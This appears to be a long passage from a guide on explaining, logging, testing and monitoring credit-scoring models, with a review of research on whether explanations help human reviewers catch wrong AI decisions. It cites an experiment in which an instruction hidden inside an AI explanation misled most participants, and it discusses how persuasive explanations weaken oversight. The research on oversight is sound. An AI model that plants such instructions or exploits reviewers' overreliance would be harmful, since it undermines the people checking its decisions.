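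Some methods try to stop the model from making things up as it writes an explanation. Sun includes two techniques that aim to keep explanations faithful to the prediction process while making them concise and coherent. One guides the writing with the parts of the input that an attribution method has highlighted. This keeps the explanation closer to the highlighted parts, but it also carries over any mistakes in the highlighting.

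A lender writing a refusal letter with four standard reasons can avoid the problem by having software fill in fixed sentences. Generated prose is more useful to a validator who wants to ask follow-up questions about hundreds of features and can check the answers against the original numbers.

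## Producing, recording and testing explanations in a deployed system

A loan applicant may ask about a refusal months after the lender made it. By then the lender may have retrained the model, updated its software and corrected some of its data, so a new explanation could describe a different decision. The lender can explain the original decision only if it made a record at the time and tested the explanation method before relying on it.

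### From release to replay

When the lender releases a model, it should also fix the explanation method and the baseline, and give each a version number. Otherwise the explanations can change while the model stays the same. Suppose the lender measures attributions against the average applicant and updates that average every month. If the share of applicants with two missed payments rises from 20% to 40%, the attribution to missed payments for the applicant who scores 26 will fall from 8.5 points to 6.4.

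Fixing the method in advance also stops the lender from choosing one after a complaint. When the baseline is a just-approved applicant, missed payments get a score of 0, so a lender in a dispute over its payment data could choose that baseline to make the data look irrelevant.

When the model scores an application, the system stores the inputs, the model version, the score, the limit and the explanation with its settings. A reviewer can later replay the decision in three steps:

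1. Run the stored model version on the stored inputs. If the score isn't 26, the model or the software that runs it has changed.
2. Recompute the explanation with the stored baseline, settings and random seed (the number that starts the software's random sampling). If the attributions differ, the cause lies in the explanation software or its settings.
3. Rebuild the inputs from the applicant's original data. If they differ, someone has changed the data or the rules for converting it.

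This order isolates the cause of any difference. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, warns that without such a record, an auditor who gets a different answer on replay cannot tell whether sampling, a new model version or a changed input caused the difference.

A successful replay shows that the record is accurate, but the decision may still be wrong. If the two missed payments never happened, the replay will give 26 again.

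### The refused applicant's record

The table shows a complete record for the applicant, with invented details.

| Field | Entry | What a reviewer could not establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case and time | Application 1047, 3 December 2026, 10:14 | Which letter and which policy belong to the decision |
| Model version | Credit model 1.0 | Whether a different score on replay comes from a new model |
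| Original data | Debt of €10,400; payments missed in May and June, reported by the applicant's bank; account opened in January | Whether the source data was wrong |
| Inputs as the model saw them | D = 1, M = 1, A = 1 | Whether the lender converted the data correctly |
| Conversion rules | Version 3: debt above €10,000 is high, and an account under 12 months old is young | Why €10,400 counted as high debt |
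| Score and limit | 26; refuse at 20 or more | Whether the decision followed the policy in force |
| Explanation method | Exact Shapley values of the score, software version 2.1 | Whether a software update changed the explanation |
| Baseline | Clean record, score 8 | Whom the attributions compare the applicant with |
| Settings and seed | All 8 feature sets, so no random sampling | For a sampled method, whether a small difference on replay is chance |
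| Attributions | Missed payments 10, debt 6, account age 2 | What the credit officer saw |
| Officer's review | Opened the payment record at 10:20, confirmed the refusal at 10:26 | Whether a person checked the decision, and how |
| Reasons sent | High debt and two missed payments, letter of 4 December | Whether the applicant received the true reasons |

The lender needs to keep both the original data and the inputs the model received. Suppose the lender later raises the cut-off for high debt to €12,000. A reviewer who rebuilds the inputs from the original debt figure of €10,400 under the new rule will get low debt and a score of 18, and will wrongly conclude that the refusal was a mistake.

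Conversion rules can also change an explanation directly. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers kept a trained model the same and changed only how they represented its inputs. Ordinary choices, such as grouping ages into bands, changed the importance SHAP assigned to features.

The software version matters because explanation libraries contain mistakes. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested Captum, a popular library, and found that its implementation of DeepLIFT, an attribution method for neural networks, applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. On one test, the default implementation had an average error of 62.9, which fell to zero once they corrected the step. If a lender installed a corrected version, it could no longer reproduce its old explanations, and only the version number would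 indicate why.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. It covers most of the explanation fields, including the baseline, the treatment of missing features, the number of samples and the seed. Sarpong and Commey wrote it for research studies, so it leaves out the officer's review and the letter. The ICO also advises organisations to keep an audit trail of who receives explanations and to track how each model version differs from the last.

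Even if a lender saves all the right files, a reviewer may be unable to find the evidence or rerun a decision if the files are poorly organised. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this by giving a language model 44 records of automated work on trading strategies and asking it to find particular pieces of evidence. When the files were organised by stage and linked, the model found all the evidence, and all 44 decisions could be rerun. When the same files were unorganised, it found 43.2% of the evidence, and no decision could be rerun. The model had a limited number of lookups, so a patient human might do better, but a lender can easily avoid the problem by putting the application number and the version numbers in every file.

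*Record Sufficiency* (2026) goes further and requires organisations to make a single record when they issue a decision, with enough in it for a reader to understand that decision. Its cases concern objects, such as images and registry entries, but the principle suits a credit refusal. The exception is bulky material such as a baseline dataset, which the lender can store once. Each record needs the file's name and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The lender must keep the file as long as any record refers to it.

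### Logging and retention under the AI Act

Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* advises providers to decide what to log based on their risk assessment and the system's purpose. Article 12 doesn't expressly require anyone to store an explanation.

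Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same rule for deployers. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period. Financial institutions that EU law already subjects to internal governance rules must keep the logs with their financial services documentation, so a bank has to check the rules for that documentation to find its retention period. These duties start on the same postponed dates as those in Articles 11, 13 and 14.

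Six months is too short for much of what a lender needs. An applicant who spends a year paying off a debt and then applies again might want to know the reasons for the first refusal. Validators also have to wait to see who defaults. The models in FinRegLab's study predicted default within two years, so checking them would require records at least that old. But each record holds sensitive personal data. The lender could delete names and addresses early and keep the inputs, scores and attributions for longer, though people with unusual finances might still be identifiable.

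Technical standards should eventually give more detail. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a final draft and that a European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was still at the enquiry stage.

Logs that cover only the model also omit what people did with its output. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles and weak oversight, which a log of inputs, outputs and versions does not capture. At the lender, the example record includes the time the officer opened the payment record, because a logged click on "confirm" would not show whether the officer had looked at it.

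### Six acceptance tests

Before release, a validator should test the explanation tool as well as the model. The lender could run the first five tests below on a sample of past applications. The pass criteria are examples, which the lender would have to justify for its own use.

| Test | Procedure | Example of a pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Add up the attributions and compare the total with the score minus the baseline score | A difference below 0.01 points in every case |
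| Repetition | Explain each case 20 times with different seeds | The same top two features in at least 19 runs, for 95% of cases |
| Removal | Set features to their baseline values, starting with the highest-ranked | The score falls faster than with a random order in 95% of cases |
| Randomisation | Explain a copy of the model with random weights, or one trained on shuffled outcomes | An average rank correlation with the original explanations below 0.2, where 1 means the same order |
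| Planted cause | Explain a copy of the model with a known rule added | The added feature ranks first in 95% of the cases where it has the largest effect |
| Readers | Ask intended readers questions that they should be able to answer from the explanation | At least 90% correct answers to each question |

**Sum.** The applicant's attributions pass, because 10 + 6 + 2 = 18 and 26 − 8 = 18. The test catches engineering faults, such as an explanation that uses the wrong baseline or describes an intermediate value instead of the final score. It cannot show that the points belong to the right features, because 2 for missed payments, 6 for debt and 10 for account age would also pass. Sarpong and Commey note that methods that guarantee completeness pass it trivially.

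**Repetition.** The validator has to vary the seed, because with a fixed seed a sampled explanation comes out the same every time. That is useful for replay, but it can hide the fact that another seed would have given a different main reason. A related test keeps the seed and changes the inputs slightly:

max-sensitivity = largest ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ for any y within distance r of x

Here φ(x) is the list of attributions for applicant x, and the bars measure the size of the difference between two lists. A large value isn't always a fault, because the model itself may respond sharply to a small change. Stability also doesn't establish faithfulness, since a tool that printed "missed payments, debt, account age" for every applicant would pass both tests perfectly.

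In a removal test, removing the applicant's missed payments, then debt, then account age lowers the score from 26 to 14, 10 and 8. Averaged over all possible orders, the scores would be 18.7, 12.7 and 8. The ranking passes because its order lowers the score faster than average. FinRegLab's perturbation test worked on the same principle.

A stricter version, called infidelity, checks the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. It is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes in the score. The attributions predict that removing the applicant's features one at a time will lower the score by 10, 6 and 2, but it falls by 12, 8 and 2. Infidelity is therefore (4 + 4 + 0) / 3 = 2.7. These attributions are exact Shapley values, so the error comes entirely from the interaction between debt and missed payments. A validator should use infidelity to compare methods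 and not expect it to be zero.

Like permutation importance, both versions can create applicants who could not exist, and retraining the model to avoid this is expensive.

Adebayo and colleagues introduced the randomisation test, in which an engineer scrambles the model and checks whether the explanation changes. An explanation that stays the same cannot be describing what the model learned. Guided backpropagation, a method for highlighting parts of images, failed the test. Sarpong and Commey's table of published results shows passes for integrated gradients but has no entries for Kernel SHAP, Tree SHAP or LIME, so a lender using one of these should run the test itself. Passing is weak evidence on its own, because a tool that produced random numbers would also pass, though it would fail the repetition test.

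In the **planted cause** test, the engineer makes a copy of the credit model that adds 12 points for applications from one branch. For the same applicant at that branch, the explanation should give the branch 12 points and rank it above missed payments. This is the only one of the technical tests with a known right answer. However, a tool that finds a simple planted rule could miss a more complicated one that the model learned from data.

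The lender could show credit officers an attribution chart and ask them whom it compares the applicant with and whether paying off the debt would lead to approval. The correct answer to the second question is that the chart doesn't show this, because the model without an interaction produced an identical chart but a different outcome. Correct answers show that officers understand the explanation, but not that they would notice a wrong refusal.

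The lender should choose its tests and pass marks before it sees any results. Sarpong and Commey cite research in which the method that ranked highest on one measure of faithfulness often ranked lowest on another, so a vendor who picked the measure afterwards could make almost any tool look good.

### How common methods perform

Lee and colleagues ran planted-cause tests on small neural networks that they built by hand, so they knew what score each feature should get. The table gives the mean squared error for four methods. Lower errors are better, and they can be compared only within a column.

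| Method | Simple weighted sum | Interacting features | Features that cancel each other | Logical AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.010 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.355 |
| LIME, linear version | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.064 |

All four methods were accurate on a weighted sum, but none was best at everything else. Kernel SHAP's errors are surprising because it estimates the same Shapley values as Shapley value sampling, which averages a feature's effect over randomly chosen orders. Lee and colleagues attribute the errors to its weighted sum, which they say suits non-linear models badly. But that sum gives exact Shapley values for any model if the software uses every feature set, so too few samples seem a more likely cause. A lender that kept a library's default sample size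 could have the same problem.

The "right" answers also depend on how they are derived. Lee and colleagues derived them by setting inputs to a baseline, so a method that divides a shared effect differently scores lower even if it describes the model accurately. A lender can avoid this problem by planting a cause whose effect does not depend on other features, such as the 12 points for a branch.

Comparisons on trained models mostly favour SHAP over LIME. *VARSHAP* (2025) ranked methods on measures of faithfulness, robustness and complexity, and Kernel SHAP had a better average rank (3.74) than three versions of LIME (5.51 to 5.81). *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME in a fairness test. FinRegLab's results on complex credit models also favour SHAP.

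The choice of explanation method may matter less than the data. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and a method that removes one feature at a time on 32 datasets. The quality of the explanations seemed to depend mainly on the dataset's complexity and the distribution of its features, and more accurate models did not consistently have better explanations. A lender therefore cannot assume that its model's explanations are good because the model is accurate or because the method did well on someone else's benchmark.

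### Monitoring shifts in attributions

After release, the lender can average the size of each feature's attributions over many applicants and watch for changes. Suppose a bank's data feed stops reporting missed payments. The model keeps producing scores, and nobody will see the extra defaults for months, but the average size of the attributions for missed payments falls immediately.

Some tools summarise such changes with a ranking score called normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, which documents a monitoring tool from Amazon's cloud business, defines it as follows:

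NDCG = DCG / iDCG

DCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

iDCG = Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

Here a is a feature's importance in the training data, fᵢ is the feature ranked i-th in training, and f′ᵢ is the feature ranked i-th in deployment. Dividing by the logarithm gives more weight to the top ranks. A score of 1 means the order has not changed.

Suppose the importances in training were 10 for missed payments, 6 for debt and 2 for account age, and debt now ranks first:

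NDCG = (6/1 + 10/1.585 + 2/2) / (10/1 + 6/1.585 + 2/2) = 13.31 / 14.79 = 0.9002

The AWS tool raises an alert only when the score falls below 0.90, so it would not flag this change in the model's main reason. If account age overtook debt for second place, the score would be 0.96, which would not trigger an alert either. Yet an auditor might most want to know about the second change, since account age can be a proxy for the applicant's age.

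NDCG is also unaffected by changes in importance that leave the order of the features the same. If the importance of missed payments fell from 10 to 6.5, the score would still be 1. Before choosing an alert level, the lender should simulate the faults it wants to detect, such as a broken payment feed, and check the resulting scores.

When the tool raises an alert, the file contains one combined score and no field for the feature whose attribution changed, according to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*. But the tool also publishes the average attribution of each feature, as AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Feature Drift Analysis* explains, so the lender can set separate alerts on the features that matter most.

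AWS closed the tool to new customers on 30 July 2026. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* points them to open-source replacements. By default, one of these raises an alert when more than 30% of input features drift, which means at least 196 features in a model with 652. A lighter version raises an alert when more than 5% drift (at least 33 features) or when a feature that the customer has marked as critical drifts. A lender that relied on the percentages alone could miss a broken payment feed if it affected too few features.

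The closure also shows why records should not depend on the tool that made them. AWS's *Clarify availability change* tells customers to keep or archive any stored explanation files they need for audits. Plain files, such as tables of attributions, will stay readable after the lender changes supplier.

An increase in applications from people with high debt can raise the importance of debt and trigger an alert even when the model is working as intended. The ranking can also stay steady while the model becomes less accurate. If defaults rose by 3 percentage points among all kinds of applicant, every prediction would be too low, but the attributions would not change. The lender still has to compare predictions with repayments to check the model's accuracy.

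### Computing cost and timing

The fastest attribution methods for neural networks require one forward and one backward pass through the model. Integrated gradients requires both passes for every step between the baseline and the applicant. LIME runs the model once for every variation it generates, and Kernel SHAP runs it once for every combination of a feature set and a baseline person.

These runs can take hours of processing. Suppose the lender receives 10,000 applications a day and each model run takes 0.1 milliseconds on one processor. LIME with 5,000 variations would take half a second per applicant, or about 83 minutes for each day's applications. Kernel SHAP with 2,000 feature sets and 100 baseline people would take 20 seconds per applicant, or about 56 hours for each day's applications. The lender could use more processors or fewer samples, but fewer samples make the explanations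 less stable. If the model consists of decision trees, Tree SHAP avoids this trade-off because it computes SHAP values exactly and is usually much faster.

Some explanations are needed immediately. For example, a credit officer needs one before confirming a refusal, and the refusal letter must give accurate reasons. For approvals, the lender could store the inputs and settings and compute an explanation only when someone asks. This saves computing time but works only while the lender can still run the original model and software.

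Explaining only refusals would also distort the monitoring, because every applicant refused under the credit model has both high debt and missed payments. The lender should therefore explain a random sample of approvals too.

### Different views of one record

Few readers need all twelve fields. International insurance guidance that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise recommends giving auditors and supervisors more technical detail than policyholders. The ICO similarly warns against overwhelming people with technical details or giving them commercially sensitive information. The lender could draw these views from the same record:

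| Reader | What the view includes |
|---|---|
| Credit officer | Score and limit, dates and source of the missed payments, and the data errors that would reverse the decision |
| Applicant | The main reasons, the personal data used, what would have changed the decision, and how to ask for a review |
| Validator | Inputs, attributions, baseline and settings for many cases, without names |
| Auditor | Versions, the officer's actions, the letter and the result of a replay |

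Drawing every view from one record makes contradictions like the one in CK's case less likely. If the letter and the officer's screen both use the record for application 1047, they at least describe the same result.

Software or staff can still make errors when they turn the record into words, so the lender should check each letter against the record before sending it. Software can rerun the model with the cited factors set to their baseline values and check whether the decision changes. Resetting debt and missed payments lowers the score to 10, so a letter that cites them passes. A letter that cites only the new account fails, because resetting that factor lowers the score only to 24, which is not enough to change the decision.

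## Do explanations help people catch wrong decisions?

A credit officer can have an accurate record, a well-tested explanation and the authority to override the model, and still fail to overturn a wrong refusal. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving people cases with known answers, showing them a model's output with or without an explanation, and recording whether they accept it. Explanations have often made people agree with the model more, which helps when the model is right, but have rarely helped people notice when it is wrong.

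### Counting both kinds of override

Suppose the lender's officers review 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, of which 100 are wrong. The table compares review without explanations, review with explanations, and no review.

| | Without explanations | With explanations | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions overridden | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Right decisions overridden | 90 | 45 | 0 |
| Errors left | 60 + 90 = 150 | 70 + 45 = 115 | 100 |
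| Accuracy | 85% | 88.5% | 90% |

With explanations, the officers are more accurate overall, but they catch 10 fewer wrong decisions than before. All of the improvement comes from leaving more right decisions alone. There would have been fewer errors if the officers had not reviewed the model's decisions.

The officers may still be worth having, because the two kinds of error can differ in cost. If missing a wrong decision costs c times as much as overturning a right one, the total cost is 60c + 90 for review without explanations, 70c + 45 for review with them, and 100c for no review. No review is cheapest when c is below 1.5, and review with explanations is cheapest when c is between 1.5 and 4.5. Above 4.5, review without explanations is cheapest, even though explanations raise accuracy.

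An experiment also needs a group that works without the model, because people get some hard cases wrong on their own. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. On questions that the AI got wrong, lay people were wrong 75.5% of the time when they saw its answer and 53.6% of the time without it. Only the difference of about 22 points is evidence of overreliance.

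Asking reviewers how much they trust a system cannot replace these counts. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may trust a system simply because it agrees with them. They reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance through behaviour. Explanations and other interventions improved reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so the results are a weak guide to how experienced staff would behave.

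A lender doesn't know which of its real refusals are wrong, but it can create cases with known answers. For example, it could add a false missed payment to some past applications, mix these into an officer's work, and count how many the officer catches. It should also count needless overrides on unaltered applications.

### Early experiments with wrong advice

Even experts follow wrong advice from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. This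 is severe automation bias, though a simulated product with so many errors may not be typical of hospital use.

Explanations might protect people by exposing the model's bad reasons. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. Everyone saw some cases without AI, some with an ordinary model, and some with a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps marking the parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

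Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost when they used the biased model, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a moderate benefit remains possible. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians performing worse than with no AI.

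The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which lie outside the lungs and are irrelevant to pneumonia. Despite this warning, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

Later medical studies have found similar limits. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a test with 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Seeing the AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the image areas that influenced the prediction raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that biased answers from the models greatly reduced their benefit to doctors, and that adding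 written chain-of-thought reasoning did not restore it.

### Two meta-analyses

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference, and the researchers suggested that the field pay less attention to both.

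People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment included in the analysis, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. With the same interface and an equally accurate AI, people were only 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, and the combination reached 69%, below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are weak at a task are also weak at judging when to trust the AI. If so, reviewers will find it harder to improve on the AI's decisions as models get better.

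An October 2026 update partly revises the finding on explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (by 0.35). This time, the gains over people working alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation than in those where it didn't.

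The link is only a correlation, since experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in many other ways. It also concerns improvement over unaided people, which an explanation could produce just by persuading people to accept more of a good model's answers, as in the invented case. To find out whether explanations help people catch errors, researchers have to separate the cases where the model is right from those where it is wrong.

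### More agreement without more error-catching

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, made this separation in an experiment with 240 people experienced in buying or evaluating used cars. Participants judged whether asking prices were reasonable. They all saw a verdict from GPT-5.1 based on both photographs and technical details. Some also saw the model's separate verdicts from the photographs and the details, some saw explanations in words, and some saw both. The researchers chose listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time.

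The table converts the results to 1,000 judgements, of which the model would get 250 wrong.

| Display | Right verdicts overridden | Wrong verdicts overridden | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 242 | 109 | 383 |
| With separate verdicts | 209 | 91 | 368 |
| With an explanation | 211 | 100 | 361 |
| With both | 170 | 89 | 331 |

Errors fell with each addition, but every group made more errors than the model alone. Explanations raised the share of the model's right verdicts that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of its wrong verdicts without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a significant difference. Mishra and colleagues report an improvement in "appropriate reliance", which they measure by the share of correct final decisions, and that share can rise even if reviewers catch no more of the model's errors.

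Non-experts who checked factual claims showed a similar pattern. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people each saw eight claims, with an AI verdict and a percentage showing how certain the AI was. They could use the verdict or say that more research was needed. People given reasons for the verdict used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time, compared with 32.1% for those given reasons for the AI's uncertainty and 35.5% for those who saw only the verdict and percentage restated in a sentence. These differences were not significant.

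Everyone in that experiment could open the two documents behind a verdict with one click. Warren and colleagues suggest that this made the type of explanation less important, which is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group without the documents. Also, half of the verdicts were wrong, which may have made participants more suspicious than an officer who rarely sees a mistake.

In a third experiment, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, 2026) gave people questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, along with the model's two most likely answers and a brief explanation for each. People's accuracy on these questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. But it rose by 17.4 points where the model's answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not significant. Participants tended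 to fix on the first answer even when the second was correct. No group saw the answers without explanations, so the experiment cannot show how much the explanations contributed.

Chen and colleagues did make that comparison, with less favourable results. Written reasons significantly increased overreliance compared with showing the AI's answer alone. Highlighting relevant words in the text did not significantly increase it, and neither type of explanation significantly improved accuracy.

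### Radiologists given step-by-step reasons

The strongest recent result in favour of explanations comes from medicine. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases each. One group had no AI. The others got GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

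Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw five possible diagnoses, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Because the participants were specialists writing their own diagnoses, the result is more relevant to professional oversight than those of most online experiments.

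Part of the advantage came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, which could account for up to 5 of the advantage's 7.2 points. The advantage remained after statistical adjustment for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the formats were all correct or all incorrect, the reasoning had no significant effect. They note that this comparison leaves out the cases where the AI's help could have differed most.

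The results were clearer when both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. Radiologists then followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with a standard answer. With the list of five, they followed the wrong first choice 80.0% of the time. The step-by-step format therefore seems to have helped radiologists use good advice, but it had almost no effect on how often they followed bad advice. The result for the list gives designers a reason to doubt that offering alternatives encourages independent thought.

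### Why reviewers miss errors

One proposed cause is that people take an explanation as a sign of competence. They read a fluent paragraph as evidence that the model has considered the case carefully, whatever the paragraph says. Mishra and colleagues' results fit this account. Explanations made people agree with the model more often, and the researchers could not detect a difference in this effect between right and wrong verdicts. Separate verdicts based on the photograph and the technical details had a similar effect. When the two verdicts agreed, people treated the agreement as proof and followed the model more often, even though the researchers had chosen the listings so that the model was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed.

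Checking an explanation also takes effort. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out. In one case, they hid an instruction in the explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants shown this case, 87% missed the instruction. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation.

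The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. People who skimmed that case weren't simply careless, because they had little reason to read on. Final decisions made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took over 20 seconds, probably because people slowed down for hard cases. Skimming saves time when the model and the reviewer are both right, but it misses the mistakes they share, because a reviewer who agrees with the model has no reason to check.

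If a credit officer needs five minutes to check a refusal fully and 10% of refusals are wrong, the officer spends at least 50 minutes for each mistake found. An employer that allows one minute per case has in effect decided that most explanations will go unchecked. Explanations can also add to the work. Chen and colleagues' participants took about 6 or 7 seconds per question when they saw only the AI's answer, and 10 to 13 seconds when they also saw written reasons or highlighting.

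*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify. People may also rely on an explanation instead of checking the evidence. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 83% of people without a written explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one.

Many explanations would not let even a careful reader verify the answer. A chart that assigns 10 points to missed payments shows the officer what the model used, but not whether the applicant missed any payments. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, a clinician who noticed that a heatmap highlighted bones likewise had a reason to distrust the model, but still had to work out the diagnosis from other information. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people's ability to independently verify a claim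 predicted their reliance better than the presence of an explanation did.

These causes call for different changes, and better prose would help with neither. If the main problem is persuasion, the lender should remove confident prose from the officer's screen. If it is the time and effort checking takes, the officer needs more time or quicker access to the payment record.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

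In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested the first two changes together. They built an AI fact-checker for sentences written by Google's Gemini model. It searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. They showed different parts of its output to different groups of people.

The experiment focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker had low confidence. The fact-checker was right on only 60.5% of them, and people working alone were more accurate. The table shows people's accuracy for some of the displays.

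| Display | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (not a significant change) |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse |
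| Two opposing arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

The full explanation was the most helpful display when the AI was right, but among the most harmful when the AI was wrong. Only the display with quotations and search results helped people when the AI was right without harming their decisions when it was wrong. The quotations were probably useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them, because people could read them and reach their own conclusions.

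At the lender, the equivalent would be a screen that shows the bank's report of the two missed payments, with dates and source, before it shows the score of 26. The officer might then notice that one payment was due on a day when the bank's systems were down. The officer couldn't notice this from a sentence saying only that missed payments were the main reason for refusal.

The benefit did not last. Jain and colleagues later repeated the test with the same pool of people, who by then had more practice. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the low-confidence sentences, quotations no longer helped significantly, and the full display with verdicts and confidence lowered accuracy. The researchers didn't assign people at random to have more or less practice, so something else may have changed between the tests. Even so, a display that helps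 a lender's new officers may no longer help them a year later.

Evidence can also persuade people for bad reasons. Warren and colleagues removed source names from their documents, and some participants tried to guess a document's reliability from its style. Several treated statistics as a sign of quality. A reviewer therefore needs to see a record's source as well as its content.

### Deciding before seeing the output

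Another remedy is to make reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's. Spillner and colleagues summarise three earlier tests of this. Buçinca and colleagues found that this and similar designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them less. Green and Chen found that it improved the joint performance of people and AI. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, people who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI, which could mean that they caught more of its errors or that they rejected more of its good advice.

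In Spillner and colleagues' own experiment, people were right 65.5% of the time on their first decision and 72.3% after seeing the AI's suggestion. The AI was right in about 73% of cases. Deciding first did not make people read the explanations carefully, since all the figures on skimming come from participants who decided first. They spent about 46% less time on the AI's suggestion when it agreed with their first choice.

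Reviewers who judge more independently of an AI can be less accurate. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, when the interface highlighted relevant words, trained tutors agreed with 65% of the AI's wrong answers, while lay people agreed with 79%. The tutors were still less accurate overall (71% against 76%) because they also rejected more of the AI's correct answers.

If the lender's officers decided first, they would assess each application from the original documents before opening the score, which could take longer than the current review. The lender could require this for a random sample of applications. Recording officers' decisions before and after they see the score would also show how often they change their minds and, in the planted cases, whether the change was for the better.

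### Showing uncertainty

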